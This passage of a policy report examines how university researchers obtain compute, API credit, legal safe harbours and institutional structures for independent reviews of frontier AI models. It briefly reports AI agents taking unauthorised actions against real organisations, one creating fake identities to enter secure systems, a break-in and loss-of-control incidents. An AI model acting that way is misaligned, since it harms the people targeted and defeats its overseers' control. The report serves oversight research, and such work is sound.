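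In Utah, one such partnership between the state, the university, a family foundation and two companies is spending $50 million over five years on a supercomputer with 264 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Each of its 33 machines has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, just enough to hold an open-weight model with a trillion weights, which takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Researchers in states without a wealthy donor may have to wait for a hub or apply to NAIRR.

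### Inspecting a large model from a laptop

Even with GPU time, a research group that wants to study a large model has to download hundreds of gigabytes, spread the model over many chips and write software to read its activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, does this work for researchers. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared GPUs and lets researchers study their internals over the internet. NSF funds NDIF, which uses DeltaAI, one of the NAIRR machines.

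Suppose a researcher wants to train a lie detector on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, as Goyal and colleagues did. With NDIF, the work goes like this:

1. The researcher installs a free software library, NNsight, on a laptop. It loads an outline of the model that shows its 80 layers but contains no weights.
2. The researcher writes a short program that feeds 10,000 true and false statements to the model and saves the activations halfway through, at layer 40.
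3. NNsight sends the program to NDIF, where the full model is already in memory.
4. NDIF runs the statements through the model and sends back only the activations that the researcher asked for.
5. The researcher trains the probe on the laptop.

The last step needs little computing because the results are small. At each layer, this model represents a token as 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. Saving one token per statement takes around 160 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights.

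Researchers can also change activations while the model runs, for instance to suppress its recognition of tests. Many groups can share one copy of the model. This saves a lot of hardware, because a model with a trillion weights occupies all its chips even when nobody is using it.

NDIF can't offer remote inspection of Claude or GPT-6 Astra because it doesn't have their weights. But it has shown that remote inspection is practical, so a developer that refuses to offer it on its own servers would have to cite security or secrecy rather than engineering difficulty.

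### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's national programme is open to academics at Canadian institutions and the people they sponsor. Those who need larger amounts of computing time enter an annual competition. The 2025 competition received 702 applications and awarded 31% of the GPU time requested, up from 21% a year earlier (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). The shortage may be less severe than these figures suggest, because the Alliance finds that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they use.

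The competition is slow. The 2026 round closed on 4 November 2025, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*. One winner, a Dalhousie University project on AI for livestock, could start on 7 April, 22 weeks later, according to A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026). A group that missed the deadline would probably get no guaranteed time until spring 2027.

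For smaller amounts of computing, however, Canada is faster than NAIRR. Anyone with an account can use idle GPUs without writing a proposal. The Alliance doesn't guarantee how much computing time they will get, but it says many groups reach or exceed the minimum for entering the competition, roughly equivalent to two H100s for a year. A Canadian group could start testing a new open-weight model on the day it came out, if it was willing to wait in the queue. This would help reviewers more than a larger allocation that arrives months later.

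The largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, four times as many as the five NAIRR systems combined.

| | NAIRR | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main capacity | 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation, plus older and donated ones | Equal to about 1,600 H100s | 5,448 GPUs of the H100 generation in Bristol, plus about 1,000 Intel GPUs in Cambridge |
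| Who can apply | Researchers and educators based in the United States; most resources don't require citizenship | Academics at Canadian institutions and people they sponsor | Researchers based in the UK, and some companies |
| Speed | 2 weeks for a start-up project, up to 3 months for research, plus 1–3 weeks to set up | Immediate for idle GPUs, about 5 months for guaranteed time | Depends on the call |

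The number of chips is only a rough guide to how much computing a reviewer can get, because all three countries share their machines among many fields. Canada is also expanding its capacity. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada planned to spend up to C$40 million on dedicated AI clusters in the 2025–26 financial year, according to *The Alliance invites proposals to expand artificial intelligence compute resources*.

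The Canadian competition covers processors, GPUs, storage and cloud machines but not API credit. NAIRR offers model services, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so American groups that want to test closed models have an unusual advantage.

### Reviews that don't fit the rules

NAIRR's API credit comes with a conflict of interest. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on the committee that matches projects with resources. Applicants can ask NAIRR to hide their proposal from companies, but only if all the resources they request are government-funded. If a group wants Anthropic's credit to test whether Claude deceives people, Anthropic may therefore see the proposal and could help decide how much credit the group gets. There is no evidence that a company has used this position to block a critical project. NAIRR could remove the problem by buying credit at the normal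 price and leaving developers out of decisions about projects that test their models.

Testing before release is even harder to do with a NAIRR allocation. NAIRR publishes each project's name, abstract and resources and requires open results, whereas developers usually want to keep the existence and findings of an early test secret. A group could use its allocation to develop the method on an open-weight model, publish that part, and then run the confidential test with other funding. It couldn't easily reserve an allocation for an unannounced model, because NAIRR wants applicants to be ready to start immediately.

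Hacking tests also need a sealed network, as the HuggingFace break-in showed, and the managers of a supercomputer with thousands of users may not want an agent that attacks software there at all. Chameleon, another NAIRR resource, may be more suitable because researchers can rent whole physical machines and control the software on them. But they would still have to isolate those machines and persuade Chameleon's staff that they had done so.

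Shared machines are also busiest when academics most need them. Participants in the 2024 workshop worried about long queues before conference deadlines, when hundreds of groups want to finish their experiments. The release of an important open-weight model could cause a similar rush. A national programme could reserve some of its GPUs for urgent reviews. Setting aside 16 of the 1,360 newest NAIRR chips, or about 1%, would let one group at a time run even a trillion-weight model without queuing.

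## How far do researcher access schemes and legal protections close the gap?

Developers give academics free access to their models directly, and they also provide some API credit through NAIRR. Most of this support goes to scientists who use AI to study something else, such as proteins or fusion. The schemes for studying AI models themselves are much smaller, and they keep the usual rules against harmful requests, even though testers often need to make such requests. Companies also offer testers only patchy protection against bans and lawsuits, though a European code goes further for some outside evaluators.

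### Credit for studying models

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program supports work on using AI responsibly, reducing its risks and understanding its effects on society. OpenAI lists misuse, robustness and interpretability among the topics, so most reviews of released models would fit. Researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in API credit to spend on any publicly available model within 12 months.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program similarly gives free credit for safety and alignment research but no access to non-public or experimental models, according to Anthropic's help pages from 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute put the usual amount at $1,000, "sometimes more".

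The same comparison found no funding or mentoring at Meta or xAI, and only mentoring at Google DeepMind. It didn't list Google's Gemini Academic Program, which offered academics API credit in 2025 and listed evaluation among its interests. Google's charitable arm has since committed $5 million, including $2.25 million in the first year, according to Georgia Tech (2026), which received the money. The grant is meant to help American scientists use AI in their research, not to fund reviews of AI models.

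A grant of $1,000 would cover about 6% of the large hacking test budgeted earlier, or a third of the small one. But if the tasks are short, it could pay for the roughly 3,000 runs needed to catch a rare behaviour. OpenAI lets researchers apply again, but a group that won $1,000 every quarter would need four years to pay for one large hacking test.

The wait is also long. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells successful applicants to expect their credit four to six weeks after the review ends. A group that wanted to test GPT-6 Sol, released on 22 September 2026, but just missed that month's review would probably get its credit in January or February 2027. Anthropic reviews applications every month, but its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* mentions thousands of applications a month.

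Neither scheme relaxes the rules on what users may ask a model to do. This hardly affects a study of flattery, but it is a serious problem for a test of safeguards. A group that sends a model 1,000 requests for help with malware, to see how many it refuses, looks much like a criminal to an automatic monitor. OpenAI invites researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake. A group can limit the damage from a suspension by running its harmless tests first.

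### Free access for other scientists

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which promised free access to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes the access as roughly equal to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month.

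Within two weeks OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats. It put new applicants on a waiting list and announced a lottery for the first 10,000 seats, according to an update to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Those seats could cover as little as 15% of the number requested.

On 16 November OpenAI expanded the programme to up to 200,000 researchers. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, with applications opening on 23 November. The new grants are much smaller than July's. Each provides three seats on ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan that has long cost $20 a month, so a year's grant is worth about $720. Five seats at the Pro price would have been worth $12,000.

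Anthropic made a similar offer in August, with 10,000 free or discounted Claude seats for scientists. Its AI for Science programme has given API credit to hundreds of projects since May 2025, and in August Anthropic raised the maximum per project from $20,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partner organisations in the latest expansion.

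| Scheme | Who can apply | What it provides | Duration | Models and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits | Up to $1,000 in API credit | 12 months | Any public model; usual rules |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers | About $1,000 in API credit, sometimes more (2025) | Not stated | Public models; usual rules |
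| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Research faculty and postdoctoral researchers in eligible fields | Three ChatGPT Plus seats | Up to 12 months | Models in ChatGPT, within usage limits |
| Claude team plan for scientists | Heads of research groups, who can add their members | Free standard seats; larger ones at $15 a month | One year | Biologists and chemists can use only Opus-class models |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in API credit per project | Six months under the earlier terms | Public models; usual rules |

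The first two schemes are for studying models and the other three are for using them. The largest grant for using Claude is 50 times the usual grant for studying it. The difference makes commercial sense, since a biologist who comes to depend on Claude may later pay for it, while a reviewer may publish findings that embarrass Anthropic.

### What the science schemes add to a review

A ChatGPT seat adds little to most reviews. It lets a researcher question the public product by hand, which is enough to look for bad advice in a specialist field. A hacking test needs more than a thousand automated runs, and the three Plus seats come with no API credit to pay for them. The researcher also can't remove the safeguards, keep the model version constant or see log-probabilities.

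Many people who could usefully review models by hand can't apply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits the scheme to biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics and physics. This excludes a law professor who wants to check chatbots' legal advice or a psychologist who studies emotional dependence on them, unless an eligible colleague invites them.

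Seats can still save a reviewer time on other work. The July programme included Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which could help a small group set up a benchmark or repair its software. Participants in the summer pilot estimated that their work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). They were guessing about scientific work in general, so the saving for test engineering could be quite different.

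OpenAI may study how participants use ChatGPT, though it doesn't train models on their data by default. A chemist may not mind, but this is a reason for anyone designing a secret test of an OpenAI model to do that work elsewhere.

Anthropic's larger credits would be far more useful, because $50,000 would pay for three large hacking tests. Computer science is an eligible field, so a group could apply. But Anthropic chooses projects for their scientific merit and likely impact, and screens them for biological risks. According to its help page, people who want to attack the model's safeguards get no exemption from the usage policy. If too many of their requests break the rules, Anthropic will act as it would against any other customer.

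### Access with weaker safeguards

Some programmes relax safeguards, mainly so that professionals can do legitimate work that the filters would block. Claude Fable models, for instance, block professional questions about biology and drug development, so a virologist with an ordinary account can learn very little about the models' knowledge of those fields. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions two such programmes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program.

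An approved security group could measure a model's hacking ability more accurately than it could with a normal account. But by default the cyber programme covers only internal use, such as work on an organisation's own code, and external use needs a separate application. A benchmark built from flaws in other people's software isn't clearly either one. Anthropic also generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. That is a reasonable condition for access to a dangerous tool, but it means Anthropic could read the test questions.

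### Waiting for the university's approval

A researcher who wins free access may still need the university's permission to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls the difference between winning access and being allowed to use it the "authorization gap". Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public terms of 15 access schemes on 19 September 2026. Ten met the study's conditions, including publicly available terms and a current or future application round. Six were from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the others were NAIRR and three schemes run by universities or a consortium.

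Lavinda used AI models to code the terms in two passes, neither of which had access to the other's results. Nine schemes listed at least one eligibility condition, but many gave no information about what happens after the award.

| Missing from the public terms | Number of schemes, out of ten |
|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 |
| Who is liable or accountable for use | 5 in one pass, 7 in the other |
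| A clear route from the award to the intended work without further action by the institution | 8 in one pass, 9 in the other |

The last row looks the worst but is the least certain, because it includes unclear cases and the two passes classified only five of the ten schemes the same way. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements but found only three in all ten schemes. So researchers can usually tell whether they may apply, but often can't tell from the terms whether the award will be usable.

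Lavinda also followed one award through an American university, which the paper doesn't name. A company had given Lavinda a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team. The university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public information and what approval they would need. The IT system created a ticket, but after 18 days nobody had given a substantive answer, and the university still hadn't replied when the paper came out.

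This is one request at one university, and its date comes from the person who made it, who also wrote the study. We can't infer from it how common such delays are, but it shows how the company can record 25 seats as awarded and the university one request as received while no research takes place.

Eighteen days is only 5% of a year's subscription, but it could use up the whole testing window for a review before release. A request to let an AI agent attack software would probably also raise more questions than Lavinda's did. A group that wants to test new models should therefore get approval in advance for that kind of work and for each developer's API.

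Lavinda recommends that universities name the person who decides and say how long a decision should take. The University of Maryland already publishes several routes to using Claude. Lavinda also recommends that access schemes report how many awards lead to actual use and how long that takes.

### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

Testers who try to make a model misbehave often break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing images. Such bans can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees.

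Losing an account can hurt a research group much more than paying the fees, because its other projects may depend on the same model. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts because they feared the company's reaction. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who do such research, so it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, and most of the suspended researchers remain anonymous.

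Researchers also risk being sued under American law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to an attack on a chatbot's safeguards, and a doctoral student is unlikely to want to risk a lawsuit to find out. OpenAI at least hinted at such an argument when, in a copyright case, it accused the New York Times of hacking because of how the newspaper had tested its models.

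Researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201 for work on generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from copyright law. That left voluntary promises by the companies as the most direct remedy.

Longpre and colleagues propose two such promises. In a legal safe harbour, a company agrees not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it makes every reasonable effort not to ban these people, gives them a fair appeal and restores any accounts it banned by mistake. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days, and avoid harming users. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith, because it could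 then withdraw protection from anyone whose results it disliked.

Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal law, and some tests of image generators could produce pictures that are illegal to create for any purpose. Only governments can offer that protection. The US Department of Justice took a step toward it in 2022 with a policy that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research.

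A company also needs a way to tell researchers from criminals. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, or NAIRR, approve the researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their API keys. The University of Michigan played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. This would stop developers from favouring people they know, a problem Longpre and colleagues had noticed. But universities that take weeks to approve a chatbot may not be ready for this new duty.

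OpenAI moved furthest towards the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta protected only research on traditional security flaws, and both reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Anthropic's current *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers the company's internet-facing systems, which helps someone who finds a security flaw in its website. But the no-exemption rule in Anthropic's science programme suggests that someone who tries to bypass Claude's refusals can't count on the same treatment.

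### The European code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than these company policies. Signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

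Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory to the code must have independent outsiders test it for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The developer can skip this test if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

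The second exception gives universities a useful role. Each competent university group that answers a call makes it harder for developers to use the excuse that they found no qualified organisation.

After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to the model access in Level 1, the lowest of the three access levels described earlier, and far better than $1,000 of credit for the ordinary API. Signatories must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

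The code includes a form of safe harbour for these evaluators. Signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against them for testing a model or publishing the findings, as long as the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. Evaluators must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

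Such a limit would suit universities, because many already let sponsors review papers for about that long. But the limit is part of the rules on monitoring models after release, so a group that tests an unreleased model may still face stricter terms. The promise also seems to cover only evaluators the developer has accepted, not people who test the model through a normal account.

University groups can qualify as outside evaluators if they have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security, and agree to protect confidential information. The code treats a relevant doctorate or a published evaluation method as evidence of expertise. A virology department would probably need partners who know how to test AI agents, and many computer science groups would need a virologist. Security may be the hardest condition to meet for a department where students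 share computers.

Evaluators must also be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. Free model access can't disqualify an evaluator, because the code requires developers to provide it, but a large research grant from the developer might. Developers still choose their evaluators and decide how many are adequate, so a company could keep working with the non-profits and firms it already knows without breaking the code.

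Academics might also gain access through the AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts would have legal authority behind their requests for access, but the Commission would decide which models to examine.

### A precedent from social media

Europe has tried a system in which companies don't choose the researchers. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, academics can apply for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their research has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or minors, or ways to reduce those risks.

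A national regulator vets each application. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. They can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the company has its European base makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator.

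The regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator has another 15 days to rule on that. It can take about five months for any data to arrive.

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but researchers couldn't use its procedure for getting non-public data until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. The procedure's first year is too short to show how much useful data researchers will get from it.

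The law also gives researchers a right to publicly visible platform data without vetting by a regulator. Companies have resisted even this. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right gave researchers an authority to complain to, but it didn't make the companies cooperate quickly.

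A similar law for AI would work best for reviews that can wait. Researchers could request records of how people use a chatbot after release, or logs of incidents inside a company. No current credit scheme provides either. A five-month wait would be far too long for testing an unreleased model. A regulator could shorten it by vetting research groups in advance and deciding only the model and the terms of access later. The regulator would still have to protect trade secrets, and an unreleased model is probably a more valuable secret than most of the data that social media researchers request.

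## How could a university organise a team that reviews models on demand?

University staff can rarely drop their teaching and research when a developer offers a few days to review a new model. A university could avoid this problem by running a permanent centre or hosting a government institute. It could also let its academics serve on a regulator's expert panel, or lend them to an organisation that already tests models.

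### A permanent centre

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, when the Morris worm spread across the early internet. Its staff pass each report to the companies that make the affected software and later publish a warning. CERT/CC belongs to the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon runs for the US Department of Defense. The institute began with 15 employees and now has more than 600, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Government, CMU and SEI Leaders Celebrate 40 Years of Advancing Software*.

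The institute's funding lasts longer than most grants. Its current contract runs to June 2030 and allows spending of up to $1.5 billion across the whole institute, including CERT/CC, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The Air Force committed only $416,000 when it signed. CERT/CC also receives money from CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

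AI reviewers could learn most from the centre's rules on publication. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally discloses a flaw to the public 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Vendors that disagree can add a statement. The *Reporter FAQ* explains that if a vendor doesn't respond, the centre can publish without its involvement. A review centre could adopt the same rules for released models. It couldn't impose them on a developer that was lending it an unreleased model, because the developer could refuse to lend the next one.

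CERT/CC may show unpublished reports to vendors, outside experts and its sponsors, which include government agencies. Developers might not accept that for an unreleased model. A review centre could instead let two or three employees read the most sensitive material at the developer's office under a strict non-disclosure agreement, an approach that Brundage and colleagues borrow from other industries. Their access would end with the review, in line with the time limits that Hurel and colleagues recommend.

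In 2023 the institute set up a team to respond to AI security incidents, as Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* (2023) reported. Anyone can now report an AI flaw to that team through FLARE-AI, a public website. The staff check whether other products share the flaw and, if necessary, arrange a joint response, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

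Some of the AI flaws CERT/CC handles are ordinary software faults. In March 2026, for example, its *Vulnerability Notes Database* listed one that lets attackers run their own code through SGLang, a program for running language models. Finding such a fault is very different from measuring whether a model can plan an attack, so CERT/CC is a better example of how to organise a review centre than of how to test models.

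A permanent centre also has to limit its workload. Flaws reported to CERT/CC rose from 171 in 1995 to 4,129 in 2002 (CDRinfo, *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004*, 2004). Monthly disclosures from all sources doubled during 2026, reaching 10,740 in August (Greig, in *Google*, 2026). CERT/CC reserves the right to decline cases, and a review centre would need the same right so that its staff stay free for urgent work.

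### Is a permanent centre still academic?

One objection is that such a centre is part of a university in name only. At the Software Engineering Institute, professional staff do the work, and an agreement with the Department of Defense sets the mission and scope, according to the institute's *Work with Us*. An independent non-profit could sign a similar agreement and hire the same people.

The institute does have real ties to the university. Its staff publish dozens of papers in academic journals and work with Carnegie Mellon researchers. William Scherlis, a professor at the university, advises the institute's director. Carnegie Mellon's vice president for research, who has an interest in promoting the university, says this collaboration sets it apart.

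The objection is right that professional staff do the work, but a review with a two-week deadline needs them. A university adds something if the centre can get a virologist from across the campus the next morning, and if students learn to test models alongside the centre's engineers. Joint papers don't prove that either happens. A university could make both more likely by giving professors part-time posts in the centre and setting aside projects that students can publish. But it shouldn't claim the centre has the independence of tenured academics if most of the staff depend on one sponsor for their jobs.

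### A government institute at a university

Singapore divides its AI Safety Institute between a government agency and a university. The agency, IMDA, handles policy and international agreements, and works with the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University on technical work. A government research fund and IMDA gave the centre S$50 million (about US$39 million) from October 2022, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The grant must also cover training 100 researchers and helping businesses share data safely, so only part of it pays for testing AI models.

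The centre's researchers have ordinary academic incentives. Nanyang Technological University has advertised for a research fellow to test models that handle several kinds of media and publish the results at leading conferences. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists projects at the National University of Singapore and the government research agency A*STAR, so the institute can draw on people outside its host university.

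The institute has a solid record of developing tests with other countries. It led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). That work tested two models in nine languages. The institute then worked with South Korea's institute on *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), which checked whether AI agents revealed private data while doing routine jobs such as processing refunds and setting up accounts for new employees. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models, making 660 runs in total.

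The two institutes got very different results for the same models. The best model handled data safely throughout 57% of Singapore's runs but only 35% of South Korea's. It completed the task correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. The testers attribute the gaps to differences in their set-ups and scaffolds. People who checked some of the runs also disagreed with 18% of the AI judge's safety verdicts. These discrepancies are a good reason to have more than one team review an important model, and universities could supply the additional teams.

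Neither exercise named the models it tested. Withholding the names makes cooperation easier, but it means the results can't help customers choose a product or regulators hold a developer to account. It also makes a possible conflict of interest harder to assess. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. There is no evidence that this affected a test, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic's models fared without knowing which ones the institute tested.

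Being a government hasn't guaranteed early access either. In June 2026, IMDA and Microsoft agreed to explore ways for Singapore to test frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore's government in October, but a company official said Singapore did not get priority access to unreleased models.

### A panel that a regulator can call on

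The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission lists 60 members, most of whom work in academia. According to the University of Cambridge, three current members come from one Cambridge research centre, and one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel.

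Members keep their normal jobs and serve renewable two-year terms. They can't be employees or contractors of an AI developer. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also asks applicants to declare any research support they or their institution received from interested companies over the past five years. The Commission publishes these declarations, so readers can judge the ties that the rules allow.

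For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. It pays them only for tasks that the AI Office requests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) prohibits panel members from delegating their responsibilities, so a professor can't hand a review to a doctoral student. The panel therefore provides expert judgement but not the labour for a large test. It is best suited to checking a developer's risk report or deciding which tests a model needs.

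The panel's powers make up for some of the weaknesses of ordinary academic reviewers. Suppose a rapporteur needs a developer's internal test results:

1. At least 20 of the 60 members authorise the request.
2. The AI Office takes up to two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the office agrees, the Commission can demand the documents from the developer.
4. The rapporteur and contributors read them through a secure system for a limited time.

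The two weeks begin only when the request is complete, and the developer then needs time to reply. A majority of the panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the office again has two weeks to decide what to do. Three weeks of access to an unreleased model could easily end before either procedure produced any evidence. The Commission can publish the panel's opinions but leaves out trade secrets and other confidential business information.

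Choosing the members took much longer. The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission can now consult the members without another open call. It also has a reserve list of qualified applicants.

The panel has a short public record. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models' reasoning, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had disclosed the HuggingFace break-in in July, at least ten weeks earlier, so the meeting was not a rapid response, though the panel may have discussed the break-in before then.

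The panel could do more testing in future, because its members are among the experts the Commission can appoint to evaluate models. They would still need engineers and computing power to run the tests.

### Lending academics to an evaluator

A university can lend a professor to a government institute for a fixed period, an arrangement called a secondment. The professor can then use the institute's computing, security systems and agreements with developers, so the university does not have to set up its own.

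Britain's AISI has used academics in much this way. In 2023 Yarin Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford, became a research director at the government taskforce that later became AISI, and kept the Oxford post. In the US, a standard legal route for such loans is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets a federal agency borrow a university employee for up to two years and extend the loan by up to two more. The agency and the university negotiate who pays the salary.

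AISI's work shows why a secondment is attractive. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to a Reuters report in The News. One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems. Few university groups could have got the same access, or would have wanted to deal with the consequences alone.

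Once in place, a secondee could start a new test within days, but arranging the secondment and any security clearance could take months. The host would normally keep confidential material on its own systems and decide what to publish, which is a particular problem for doctoral students. The university would also lose a teacher or supervisor during the secondment, which is harder for a small department to manage.

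People could also move from a secondment to a job at a company they had tested. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. Waiting periods would protect the review's independence, but they might put off students who expect to work in industry soon after graduating.

Governments can also borrow researchers for a single project. For an international test of AI agents, Australia used researchers from its national science agency's Data61 unit, the Gradient Institute and several other organisations, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). This is less of a burden on a university than a long secondment, but each project needs a new team.

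### How the arrangements compare

| | Permanent centre (CERT/CC) | Hosted institute (Singapore) | Regulator's panel (EU) | Secondment (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | US Department of Defense and CISA | Singapore's government | European Commission, for tasks it requests | Host, university or both |
| Who employs the staff | Carnegie Mellon | The host university, its research partners and IMDA | Members' usual employers | Depends on the agreement |
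| Confidential material | Staff may share it with vendors, trusted experts and sponsors | Reports don't name the models | Secure, temporary access for up to three members per task | Normally stays on the host's systems |
| Speed | Permanent staff; publication normally after 45 days | Planned exercises, with no stated response time | Two weeks for a decision on a complete request, then the developer's reply | Days once the person is in post |
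| What it may publish | Its own findings, even if the vendor doesn't respond | Methods, tasks and results for unnamed models | Opinions without trade secrets | Whatever the host approves |
| Main constraints removed | Grant delays, loss of skills when students graduate | Short-term funding, lack of government contacts | Weak bargaining position with developers | Lack of access, computing and security |
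| Main constraints left | Early access, competition for staff | Early access, pressure to publish papers | Lack of time and testing staff | Control over publication, lost teaching time |

A university could combine these arrangements. For example, a small permanent team could run the tests and pay professors in other departments to be available for a few days when it needs a specialist. The university would have to agree terms with these professors in advance and check them for conflicts of interest.

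### What a team of eight would cost

Suppose an American university sets up a permanent team of eight. Each review covers one model and includes:

- the large hacking test budgeted earlier, with 1,065 runs
- 110 runs of everyday tasks that check for data leaks, the number each institute ran per model in the exercise with South Korea
- 74 hours of attacks on the safeguards, about as long as Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1
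- a public report

A review might take 16 person-weeks, with four for preparation, eight for testing and four for the report and the developer's corrections. METR's deep assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Seven of the eight employees test models. Each works 44 weeks a year and spends half that time on reviews and the other half on research, training students and maintaining tests. Together they have 7 × 44 × ½ = 154 person-weeks a year for reviews, enough for nine.

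| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Director | $200,000 | Assumption |
| Three research engineers | $480,000 | Assumption: $160,000 each |
| Security specialist | $170,000 | Assumption |
| Two evaluation scientists | $220,000 | Assumption: $110,000 each |
| Project manager | $110,000 | Assumption |
| Benefits | $354,000 | Assumption: 30% of salaries |
| Machines, travel and insurance | $100,000 | Assumption |
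| Testing | $180,000 | Nine reviews at $20,000: about $16,000 for the hacking test and an assumed $4,000 for the rest |
| Overhead | $997,700 | Assumption: 55% of all the costs above |
| **Total** | **$2,811,700** | About $312,000 per review |

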